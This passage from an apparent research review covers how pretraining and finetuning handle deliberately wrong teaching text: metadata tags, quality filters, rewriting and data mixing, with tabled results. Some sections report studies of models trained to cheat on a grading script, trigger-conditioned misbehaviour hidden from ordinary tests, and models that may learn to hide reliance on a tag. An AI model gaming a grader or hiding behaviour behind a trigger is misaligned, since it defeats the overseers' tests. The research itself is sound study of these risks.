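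Tagging each sentence worked much better than tagging whole documents, which is encouraging for teaching text such as a worksheet with nine true statements and one false one. Introducing the tags in pretraining also worked much better than adding them in later finetuning. Tagging gave a better balance between good behaviour and general ability than removing the bad text, though removal did slightly better on code style.

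But Korbak and colleagues did not measure truthfulness. Although they list falsehoods among the things models pick up from the internet, their three tasks all concern properties a program can detect from the text itself. A program can recognise an insult this way, but the false sentence "Germany signed the Treaty of Versailles in 1918" looks just like a true one. A truth tag would have to come from outside the sentence, such as from the worksheet's heading or the teacher's key.

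### Web addresses and quality scores

Most later work on tags in pretraining has tried to make training faster. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) put each document's web address before its text and left the addresses out at the end of training, so the finished model could work without them. This made pretraining up to 33% faster. Adding suitable metadata to the finished model's prompts also reduced harmful outputs.

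*Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025) compared several kinds of tag in models with 1.5 billion weights, pretrained on up to 100 billion tokens of educational web text. The table gives average scores on nine tests of general knowledge, reasoning and language. The model without tags scored 46.7%.

| Tag | Before the text | After the text |
|---|---|---|
| Web address | 47.7% | 46.8% |
| Quality score, three levels | 46.6% | 47.1% |
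| Quality score, finer scale | 47.3% | 46.8% |
| Topic and format, fixed categories | 46.7% | 46.7% |
| Topic and format, free wording | 47.3% | 47.3% |

The differences are small, but a model with web addresses or fine-grained quality scores needed only 60 billion tokens to match the ordinary model at 100 billion. Coarse tags in front of the text brought no such benefit. A tag with only two values, such as "exercise" and "reference", can be useful even if it doesn't speed up learning, since Korbak and colleagues' two tokens gave strong control over what a model wrote.

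Web addresses help partly because the end of an address often summarises the page, which makes the next words easier to predict. This benefit is unrelated to the page's reliability. The quality scores rate how educational a page is, not how accurate it is, so a well-designed worksheet full of planted errors could score highly. None of the nine tests measures truthfulness.

A tag placed after the text can't help the model predict that text, so the model has to learn to predict the tag from the text. For an exercise, this would train the model to recognise errors, which the experiments on retry data suggest is easier than avoiding or repairing them.

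*MAPLE* (2026) comes a little closer to the question of which claim to accept. It finds that, for questions whose right answer depends on the place, keeping the geographic origin of news articles in pretraining gives a modest but consistent benefit beyond supplying that information in the prompt. Unlike the competing answers to those questions, which are each right somewhere, a planted error is wrong everywhere, so the tag would have to teach the model to set the claim aside altogether.

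### When tags make a model worse

A model that always gets a tag may not learn to recognise the source without one. Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, showed this with an artificial language. Each text followed one of 32 possible grammars, determined by five two-way choices. In half of the training texts, tags revealed some or all of these choices. The researchers then gave the models the start of an untagged text and checked whether they could complete it grammatically.

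| Choices revealed in training | 5-token prompt | 10 tokens | 25 tokens | 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81% | 83% | 82% | 83% |
| One | 80% | 82% | 88% | 86% |
| Three | 7% | 88% | 88% | 86% |
| All five | 0% | 74% | 83% | 82% |

With a prompt of five tokens, the models trained with the most detailed tags failed completely. Classifiers could not recover the grammar from these models' activations on such short prompts, though they could for the model trained without tags. With longer prompts, the tagged models caught up with the untagged one, and some did slightly better. The average loss on untagged text was about the same for all the models, so a developer who looked only at the loss would have missed the failure on short prompts.

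The network was small and the language was artificial, and the larger models trained on web addresses did not get worse on ordinary tests. But people often ask short questions, and a model that has always had a tag to identify exercises might not recognise a single worksheet item that a pupil pastes in, and might answer it as if it came from a reliable text. Leaving the tag off some documents is a common precaution, but Higuchi and colleagues still saw the failure after leaving it off half of theirs.

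### Tags that the text cannot overwrite

An ordinary tag is in the same token stream as the text, so later text can weaken its influence. In *Steerable by Design*, Castillo and colleagues fed the tags into the model separately. They pretrained models with 400 million and 3 billion weights, each with a second network that reads a list of features of the next stretch of text, such as its subject or style. The main network can read the second network's output but can't change it.

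The features came from a sparse autoencoder trained on another model, Gemma 3. Castillo and colleagues filtered and merged the autoencoder's 65,536 features into 844 for the larger model, and labelled each stretch of text with some features that were present and some that were absent. They also spliced unrelated passages together in the training data, so that the model had to rely on the features when the preceding text didn't help. When nobody supplies features, the model predicts its own.

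After similar chat training, the larger model was easier to steer than the 2.8-billion-weight Pythia model and more robust to adversarial prompts. It was about as steerable as a 3-billion-weight Qwen model and much more robust, despite having trained on less than 5% as many tokens. These headline results measure control and don't show whether the model's statements are more accurate.

With this design, a pupil's worksheet in the prompt could not by itself make the model start writing exercises, which solves one part of the problem of planted errors. But the features are computed from the text, and a wrong date activates much the same features as a right one. To tell them apart, the method would need another feature based on knowledge about the document.

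### When the model follows the label

A tag that is always right gives the model an easy way to reduce its training loss. In *Correct Labels Are Not Enough*, Jia and Wu (2026) used LoRA to finetune three models with 7 to 9 billion weights on multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. Every answer in the training data was correct, and each question had "(Reward: 5)" next to the right option and "(Reward: 0)" next to the others.

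The researchers then moved the high reward to a wrong option. The models chose that option 97 to 100% of the time, compared with 12 to 16% for models finetuned without labels. When the test questions had no labels, the models trained with labels still got 72 to 78% right, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the problem. The label's wording hardly mattered in training, where the nonsense label "Florp" worked as well as "Reward". Telling the models to ignore the label didn't help.

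On a school science test, a Qwen model followed the misplaced label 5% of the time if the label had been right in half of the model's training questions, and 95% of the time if it had always been right. On school maths, models trained with always-correct labels also did worse on unlabelled questions, scoring 32 to 41%, compared with 81 to 87% after training with labels that were right half the time. Jia and Wu note that the tests differed in other ways, so they can't say why accuracy fell so much only in maths.

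These labels marked single answers rather than whole documents, and the models could see them when answering, but tags in teaching text pose a similar danger. If every planted error in a corpus has a tag, the model can learn to look for the tag instead of checking the sum, and might then miss an untagged error. Anyone who can write the tag for reliable text could also use it to make a false claim more convincing. Developers could reduce both risks by leaving some errors untagged or making some tags wrong, but models also learn less from a less reliable tag, as the two-tag experiment showed.

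Models can learn to rank one label above another. When Jia and Wu put "(Correct answer)" beside the right option and the reward beside a wrong one, Llama chose the option labelled correct in 97% of cases. Because Llama was still following a label, this result is not evidence of a preference for the truth.

### Belief that depends on a tag

Sutradhar and Roger trained Qwen3-8B on tagged documents to make it believe any fact that appears in the tag, then tested it with new facts in the tag. Before training, the model acted on such a fact without attributing it to the prompt in 9% of its responses to simple questions. This rose to 65% after training on 100 facts and to 86% after training on 10,000.

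So a convention learned from many examples carries over to claims the model has never seen. Variety seems to have mattered more than repetition. In a smaller test with 40 facts, raising the number of documents per fact from 100 to 500 increased the rate only from 28% to 32%. This is the best support for the idea that a model has to see a tag on many different claims to learn it, and a warning about a single claim doesn't provide that variety.

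Preventing the belief from appearing without the tag was harder, and a low learning rate was not enough. When Sutradhar and Roger trained on the tagged documents alone, their measure of this leakage was 0.56 at the lowest rate and 0.77 at the highest, compared with 0.10 for models trained in the usual way on one fact. To reduce the leakage, they added ordinary questions with no tag, an empty tag or an irrelevant fact in the tag, all answered by the original model. They also included documents about true facts so that the model would not learn to treat the tag as a sign of falsehood.

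Under challenge, the beliefs were weaker than those of models trained on a single fact, which held to it more often when a user twice insisted that it was wrong or when a question assumed the real fact. Further training that penalised any mention of the tag helped the beliefs withstand an insistent user, but it may have taught the model to hide its reliance on the tag. A larger Qwen model, with 27 billion weights, acted on the fact in about 90% of responses but did so without citing the prompt in at most 20%, so it seems to have treated the tag mostly as an instruction.

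For planted errors, a developer would want a tag with the opposite effect, so that a model reads a claim without accepting it. Nobody appears to have trained a model with such a tag on thousands of claims. The leakage suggests that the tag would need plenty of ordinary, untagged text alongside it, which a pretraining corpus already has.

### How well models judge sources without tags

Current models learn about sources mostly from text without systematic tags, and prompting tests show the limits of what they learn. *The SMeL Test* (Ahdritz and Kleiman, 2025) gave models invented documents in the style of sources ranging from *Encyclopaedia Britannica* to fan fiction, each with a web address. The prompt told the models to ignore untrustworthy sources and to answer "I don't know" if nothing reliable was available.

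When only a bad source had the answer, the five main models repeated it in 37 to 100% of cases. They did much better when a good source contradicted it. OpenAI's o3, for example, repeated a figure from the anonymous forum 4chan 99% of the time when it was the only one given, but answered wrongly only 1% of the time when *Britannica* had a different figure. The models could also say which sources were better when asked, but they used that knowledge only to choose between two answers, not to reject an answer that had no alternative. If training works at all like prompting, a model would also tend to accept an obscure worksheet item that no other text contradicts.

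Finer distinctions between sources had almost no effect. Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026), in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, asked 13 models questions with numerical answers, then told them that a named news outlet had given a different figure. When the same claim came from two outlets, the models moved further towards the more reliable one in only 51 to 52% of cases, where chance is 50%. An outlet's popularity influenced the models about twice as much as its reliability, though both effects were weak. Larger and newer models, up to GPT-5, were better at accepting claims that improved their answer but no better at weighing sources.

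Part of the problem is that models make little use of what they have learned about which outlets are reliable. Their ratings of the outlets correlated moderately with expert ratings (0.41), but asking for a rating before the new answer raised the correlation between reliability and the size of the change from about 0.03 to only 0.09. Numerical labels seem to have even less effect. In *Metadata, Structure, or Strategy?* (2026), inverting all the confidence scores attached to retrieved text did not change accuracy over 3,000 questions.

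These results seem to clash with Schuster and colleagues' finding that models favour governments and newspapers over individuals and social media. The findings probably differ because the gap between a newspaper and an anonymous post is much wider than the gap between two newspapers. Models can also learn how far to trust other agents from a record of past interactions, as in work by Zhou and colleagues described in *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026). The first stage of the two-tag experiment supplied this kind of record through training.

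Ahdritz and Kleiman suggest conditional pretraining as a remedy because it would tell models explicitly where each text came from. Experiments so far only partly support this. Models can learn to use a tag, but a source's name alone has rarely been enough. They also need examples that link the tag to true or false text.

### A test with worksheets

An experiment on teaching text could adapt the two-stage design. Researchers would invent several thousand historical events and write about them in worksheets tagged "exercise" and articles tagged "reference". In the first stage, other documents would contradict the errors planted in the worksheets and confirm the articles. In the second stage, the model would read new worksheets and articles about events that appear nowhere else. Researchers would then ask about those events without any tag and measure how often the model accepts the claims from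 each kind of document.

Four comparisons would help to explain the result:

- Tags assigned at random would show whether the tag's record matters or only its presence.
- A tag that is new in the second stage would show whether the model learns to discount exercises, to trust articles, or both.
- A written warning in place of the tag, with and without the first stage, would show whether warnings fail because of their form or because they have no record behind them.
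- Tagging single items instead of whole worksheets would show whether the model can discount one false statement and still learn from the nine true ones around it.

The researchers should also ask the model to use the claims in other tasks, and should argue against its answers. They should test worksheets with the tag missing or wrong, to catch the failures that Higuchi and colleagues and Jia and Wu found. The models would need at least a billion weights, because the effect of the random tags was hard to see in smaller models. Finetuning would take little compute, but only pretraining could show whether the tag still matters when worksheets are a tiny part of the training data.

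## How should such text be filtered, rewritten or mixed?

Most deliberately wrong text should probably have the right answer added on the same page, or be removed if nobody can supply that answer. This advice is largely inference, because no published study appears to have pretrained models on the same teaching material treated in different ways. The nearest evidence comes from studies that pretrained models with 1.4 and 2.3 billion weights on filtered web pages, and from studies that finetuned models, mostly with 4 to 14 billion weights, on small sets of false or harmful examples.

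### How much of it is there?

Standard descriptions of web corpora don't count exercises separately. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) sorted a cleaned corpus of 200 billion tokens into 24 formats, such as personal blogs and product pages, but had no format for exercises, exams or debates. Most worksheets probably fall under tutorials, which also include cooking recipes and make up 3.6% of the corpus. *FLUX* (2026) uses a similar scheme, and tutorials make up 14.57% of its corpus, so the share depends heavily on how developers collect and clean their pages.

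Wilkening and colleagues (2024), in *ACCSAMS*, searched eight releases of Common Crawl, the public web archive behind most such corpora, for PDF files with "exam" or the German "Klausur" in their addresses. After discarding false matches, they had 900 English and 1,293 German exams. The true numbers must be higher, since many exams don't have either word in their addresses. Deliberately wrong text is presumably a small part of any corpus, but these figures can't show how small.

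### What quality filters notice

Developers often select pretraining pages with a small classifier that scores each page. The widely used FineWeb-Edu classifier was trained on a Llama model's scores for educational value. *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz, 2026) reprints the scoring instructions, which give a page up to five points. The fourth is for resembling a textbook chapter or tutorial, "including exercises and solutions". None of the five criteria mentions accuracy, so a tidy worksheet of wrong sums could outscore a correct but rambling forum post.

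Style alone can change a page's FineWeb-Edu score. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz had a Qwen model rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia, with instructions to keep every fact and add none. The average score rose from 1.19 to 1.49, and the score of one page, a review of a cup of tea, rose from 0.52 to 2.76. About 6% of the pages moved from a score of two or less to the usual passing score of three (the paper's summary gives about 7%).

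The filter also favours formats in which teaching text is common. In the corpus that Wettig and colleagues studied, it raised the share of tutorials from 3.6% to 6.7% and that of question-and-answer forums from 0.8% to 1.2%. Planted errors probably become more common too.

Filtering can separate an error from its correction. The FineWeb-Edu classifier processes at most 512 tokens at a time, so its score may not reflect the answers at the bottom of a long page. The pipeline behind *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025), a dataset of 23.6 billion pages from the company Essential AI, drops every page with fewer than 50 words. It would therefore remove a page with only the answers to ten sums, but could keep a worksheet with instructions and working.

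Essential AI also labelled each page for technical correctness, on a scale from "technically flawed" to "exceptionally correct". The Qwen model that supplied the training labels agreed only moderately with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on correctness, with a kappa of 0.52 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), compared with its average of 0.74 over all the labels. The smaller model that labelled the full dataset reached 0.72 on correctness, but agreement between models doesn't show that their labels are right.

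*An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text* (Iwamoto, Omura and Ishihara, 2026) tested error detection using errors at known locations, modelled on newspaper corrections. GPT-5.4 scored 52% at picking out the wrong words, on a measure that penalises both missed errors and false alarms. School errors should be easier to find, because the right answer is usually well known or easy to compute.

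A model can also list the errors on each page. *AutoData* (2026) prompts a Gemini model to quote every clearly wrong factual claim in a document and explain the error, but the prompt makes no exception for claims that the page identifies as false. A good refutation text could therefore get the same flag as a careless page. A developer would also have to ask whether each page corrects the errors it quotes.

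### Removing the pages

Quality filtering improves models on average but weakens some abilities. Wettig and colleagues pretrained models with 1.4 billion weights on 29 billion tokens each. FineWeb-Edu filtering raised the average score on nine tests from 51.6% to 54.2%. The largest gains were on school science questions, from 62.2% to 71.9% on an easier set and from 34.0% to 42.3% on a harder one. Scores on three tests of everyday physical and social reasoning fell by one to two points.

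Most of the average gain came from the filter's mix of topics and formats rather than from choosing better pages of a given kind. When the researchers matched that mix but chose pages at random, they recovered 84% of the gain. Combining the filter with a mix chosen to suit two of the tests raised the average further, to 56.2%, and more than made up the loss on one of the everyday reasoning tests.

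*Essential-Web v1.0* comes closer to testing the removal of errors. Essential AI built one set of maths pages by selecting for reasoning and technical correctness. It built another by ranking all the maths pages with an existing classifier for maths text, without using the correctness label. Models with 2.3 billion weights scored 21.3% on GSM8K, the test of school maths, after training on the first set and 22.4% after training on the second. The correctness label brought no visible benefit, though the sets differed in other ways and the label is noisy.

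Removing bad text can also discard something useful. Korbak and colleagues generally got better results from tagging bad text than from removing it, and models finetuned on long failed solutions did better than those trained only on the successful ones. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) mentions a 2025 finding by Li and colleagues (a different group from the one that studied formal style) that more toxic pretraining data can make toxicity less entangled with a model's other features, which should make it easier to suppress later. This may not hold for factual errors, since wrong dates lack the recognisable style that insults have.

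Safety screening also misses some harmful training data, as Balcells Obeso and colleagues (2026) showed in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*.

### Rewriting the pages

Developers already use language models to rewrite web pages for pretraining. Akter and colleagues, for example, turned maths pages into conversations. *Essential-Web v1.0* includes results for another such dataset, MegaMath Web Pro, whose makers selected maths pages with a classifier and had a Llama model rewrite the best ones.

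| Maths pages | GSM8K | Maths questions from MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| MegaMath Web, top 10% | 9.8% | 29.9% |
| FineMath, filtered but not rewritten | 26.4% | 32.3% |
| MegaMath Web Pro, filtered and rewritten | 27.3% | 41.4% |

Filtering probably accounts for most of the improvement on GSM8K, where the FineMath set did almost as well without rewriting. Rewriting may explain more of the nine-point lead on the MMLU questions. But FineMath and MegaMath started from different collections of pages, and the Llama model may have added information that wasn't in the original pages.

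None of these studies reports moving corrections next to errors. A faithful rewrite could make an error more harmful. For instance, the Wikipedia-style instructions require the model to keep exact dates and names, so it would keep a treaty's wrong year and present it in the formal prose that models tend to favour.

A freer rewrite can introduce new errors. *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining* (2025) compared 10,000 real documents with equally large samples of generated ones, and a model acting as judge found more factual errors in the generated text. The gap narrowed when the generator was trained on more real text. To correct a worksheet reliably, the rewriting model would need the teacher's answer key or a way to check its own answers, such as a program for fractions or a trusted source for historical claims.

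### Small doses of labelled falsehoods

Some researchers add falsehoods to training data on purpose. In *Just as Humans Need Vaccines, So Do Models*, Raza, Qureshi and colleagues (2025) collected 1,611 false claims about politics, health and science, each with a correction based on a fact-checker's work. They mixed these with 30,609 ordinary questions and answers, so that 5% of the examples were false claims. They then finetuned four models with 3.8 to 8 billion weights on the mixture. On average, the models rejected 76.0% of 200 new false claims, up from 45.8% before finetuning, and their TruthfulQA score rose from 40.1% to 52.5%.

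The researchers varied the dose for one of the models, Mistral 7B:

| Share of labelled falsehoods | TruthfulQA | False claims rejected | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 42.3% | 47.5% | 58.4% |
| 2% | 47.8% | 64.5% | 58.2% |
| 5% | 55.8% | 79.0% | 57.9% |
| 10% | 57.2% | 83.5% | 57.1% |
| 20% | 56.8% | 85.0% | 55.2% |

Raza and colleagues recommend 5 to 10%, because larger amounts add little and reduce general knowledge. The protection carried over only partly to other subjects. After training on health claims alone, a model rejected 84.2% of false claims about health, 68.5% of false claims about science and 61.8% of false claims about politics.

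Two things may explain why this result differs from the finding that warnings do little. Models trained on documents with warnings still had to predict text that asserted the false claim, whereas these models learned to answer a false claim by rejecting or correcting it. These models may also have known the truth beforehand, because fact-checkers had already publicly debunked the claims.

All 200 test claims in the experiment were false, so a model that rejected everything would have scored 100%. Raza and colleagues acknowledge that such training could make models refuse legitimate questions, but they didn't measure whether it did. They also compared the finetuned models only with the originals, not with models finetuned on the ordinary questions alone, so the corrections may not account for the whole improvement.

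### When clean data makes bad data worse

Clarke and colleagues found cases where mixing in correct text strengthened the effect of the errors instead of diluting it. In one case, they finetuned Qwen3-8B on 600 requests to name a bird. Each request began with the name Michael, and each answer was a now-obsolete bird name from an 1838 book. The model then answered unrelated questions like a 19th-century speaker only about 8% of the time, even when the question mentioned Michael. After they added 20,000 requests from "James" or "Alice", answered with bird names still in use, the rate rose to 71.9% for questions that mentioned Michael but stayed low for other names.

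The same thing happened with harmful behaviour. The researchers finetuned the model on examples of cheating on a task, each with an instruction that the only goal was to pass the grading script. Under that instruction, 6.7% of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, compared with 4.3% before finetuning. When four-fifths of the examples were honest answers with an ordinary instruction, the rate under the grading-script instruction was 15.7%. The rate under the ordinary instruction hardly changed, so a developer who tested only ordinary prompts would have missed the problem.

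Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple regression model. As with a warning that appears on every document, only contrasting examples can show the model whether the behaviour goes with the trigger (here the name or the instruction) or with the task, and without them it mostly attributes the behaviour to the task. With $n_p$ bad examples and $n_c$ clean ones, the share of the behaviour that appears when the trigger does is

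$$L = \frac{1}{1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q\,n_c)}$$

Here $q$ measures how closely the clean examples resemble the bad ones, from 0 to 1. The constants $a$ and $c$ represent how strongly training resists attributing the behaviour to the task and to the trigger, respectively. With Clarke and colleagues' illustrative values ($a = 50$, $c = 1{,}500$) and 5,000 bad examples, $L$ is 3% without clean data and 76% with 100,000 closely matching clean examples. If the clean examples are unrelated ($q = 0$), $L$ stays at 3%.

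The cheating experiment broadly fits this pattern. Replacing the honest answers with general instructions gave a rate of 9.7%, and replacing them with school maths problems gave 6.0%, no higher than the bad examples alone.

When a corpus includes worksheets with planted errors, correct sums elsewhere can teach a model that wrong ones belong under the heading "Find the mistake", which is what a teacher would want. They can also make that heading a trigger for other behaviour learned from the same pages. Developers can't avoid mixing the two, because any large corpus already contains plenty of correct sums. But they can test the worksheets as part of the mixture, since worksheets that look harmless on their own may cause problems when combined with other text.

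Removing the trigger isn't a simple solution either. In a related experiment, removing the names from every example eliminated the effect in all nine settings. Taking the headings off worksheets would likewise remove the cue that helps a model keep the errors out of ordinary answers.

Clarke and colleagues did not test pretraining, so it is unclear how much of this applies there. In the related experiment, Qwen3-8B needed about 500 bad examples among 100,000 clean ones to show the effect. When the bad examples were very rare, adding more clean data weakened the effect again.

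### Repair after pretraining

A developer who discovers a learned error late can finetune the finished model on correct documents, but this may damage other abilities. Nutter and colleagues avoid much of the damage with a method they call "grafting", in which they train the pretrained model and then add the change it learned to the finished model. When they planted false facts in Qwen3-14B, its average score on a set of ability tests fell from 78.9% to 63.6% with direct finetuning, but only to 78.1% with grafting. In another experiment, which changed all the weights, direct finetuning on documents about animal welfare reduced the model's score on GSM8K, a maths test, from 82% to 3%, while grafting reduced it to 65%. A developer who corrects a model's errors about fractions, for example, should therefore also test its other maths abilities.

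Grafting also lets a developer reuse a repair. In the 32-billion-weight OLMo 3, one repair trained before chat training worked on every later version the researchers tried.

All these experiments installed new beliefs or behaviour, and none corrected an error from pretraining. Correcting an error could be easier, because other texts support the truth, or harder, because the old answer may remain in the weights and interfere with the new one. The format of the correction may also matter. When Nutter and colleagues grafted changes learned from chats containing bad advice, misalignment appeared only after they multiplied the changes by about 2.5 to 3. Corrections written as chats might need the same adjustment.

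### Ten flawed sums

Suppose a page contains ten fraction sums, all solved by adding the numerators and denominators separately, and its answer key is in another file. The first sum is 1/2 + 1/3, which the page gives as 2/5. Three other texts in the corpus include the same sum and give the correct answer, 5/6. The last column shows how often 2/5 comes directly after the sum.

| Treatment | What the model reads | 2/5 after the sum |
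|---|---|---|
| Left alone | "1/2 + 1/3 = 2/5" (in the other file: "1. 5/6") | 1 in 4 |
| Removed | nothing | 0 in 3 |
| Merged with its key | "1/2 + 1/3 = 2/5", and at the end "Answers: 1/2 + 1/3 = 5/6" | 1 in 5 |
| Rewritten, error first | "1/2 + 1/3 = 2/5. No, the denominators differ. 3/6 + 2/6 = 5/6." | 1 in 4 |
| Rewritten, answer first | "1/2 + 1/3 = 5/6. Adding tops and bottoms gives 2/5, which is wrong." | 0 in 4 |
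| Tagged | "Exercise with errors: 1/2 + 1/3 = 2/5" | always with the tag, 0 in 3 without it |

Removing the page prevents the model from learning the error from it. The model then learns fractions from the other texts, but it loses an example of a mistake that pupils really make and that a tutoring system would need to recognise.

Merging the page with its key should teach the model both the right answers and what went wrong, because it no longer has to connect two files by item number. This will probably work better than a separate key, provided the key repeats each sum. But the model still reads ten errors in a row, all from the same false rule, so it may learn to continue such a page with an eleventh.

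If the rewritten page puts the error first, the model should learn to retract 2/5 after writing it. The retry-data experiments support this for random errors. These ten errors are coherent, which makes the result hard to predict, because the model may also learn to write 2/5 in the first place unless the developer uses loss masking.

If the page gives the correct answer first, it can still describe the misconception, but the wrong number never directly follows the sum. Training should therefore make the model favour the correct answer, 5/6, though nobody appears to have tested this order against the reverse. One drawback is that the model would get no practice in recovering from its own mistakes.

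A model would learn almost nothing from a tag on this page alone. If thousands of exercises carried the same tag, it would probably keep their errors out of the model's ordinary answers, but it could also become a trigger for those errors. The tag is much less certain to keep the model from learning a false claim as fact when no other text contradicts it.

For a general-purpose model, the answer-first version looks like the best choice here, since a program can check all ten sums. The effort makes little difference for sums as common as 1/2 + 1/3, but it matters more for obscure topics, where a worksheet may be one of only a few sources. If such a worksheet has no key and nobody can check it, removing it is safer.

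### How to test the result

Researchers could compare these treatments by continuing the pretraining of one model on six versions of the same corpus, one for each row of the table. Each version should contain several thousand worksheets, because a single page would have no measurable effect, along with the ordinary text that would surround them in practice. Some of the worksheets should cover invented facts. Correct fractions are so common that every version might pass a test on fractions alone. After the same chat training, each model would face three kinds of question:

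1. Direct questions, such as "What is 3/4 + 2/5?" The right answer is 23/20, and the false rule gives 5/9. This part should include true statements that sound wrong, to catch a model that has learned to reject everything.
2. Nearby cases, to catch replacement rules. In 1/2 × 1/3, it is correct to treat the tops and bottoms separately, and the answer is 1/6. A model that has learned too broad a correction might convert to sixths, keep the denominator as if it were adding, and get 6/6.
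3. Questions in exercise format. Under the heading "Find the mistake", the model should correct a wrong sum and accept a right one without inventing an error. The test should also use headings that never appeared in training, such as "Spot the slip", because Clarke and colleagues found that an instruction merely similar to the trigger brought back part of the bad behaviour.

The third part should also include unrelated questions placed inside a worksheet, because the misbehaviour Clarke and colleagues found had nothing to do with the task in the training examples. A model that passes the first two parts and fails this one may be safe for general conversation but not for a tutoring product, where many prompts will be worksheets.
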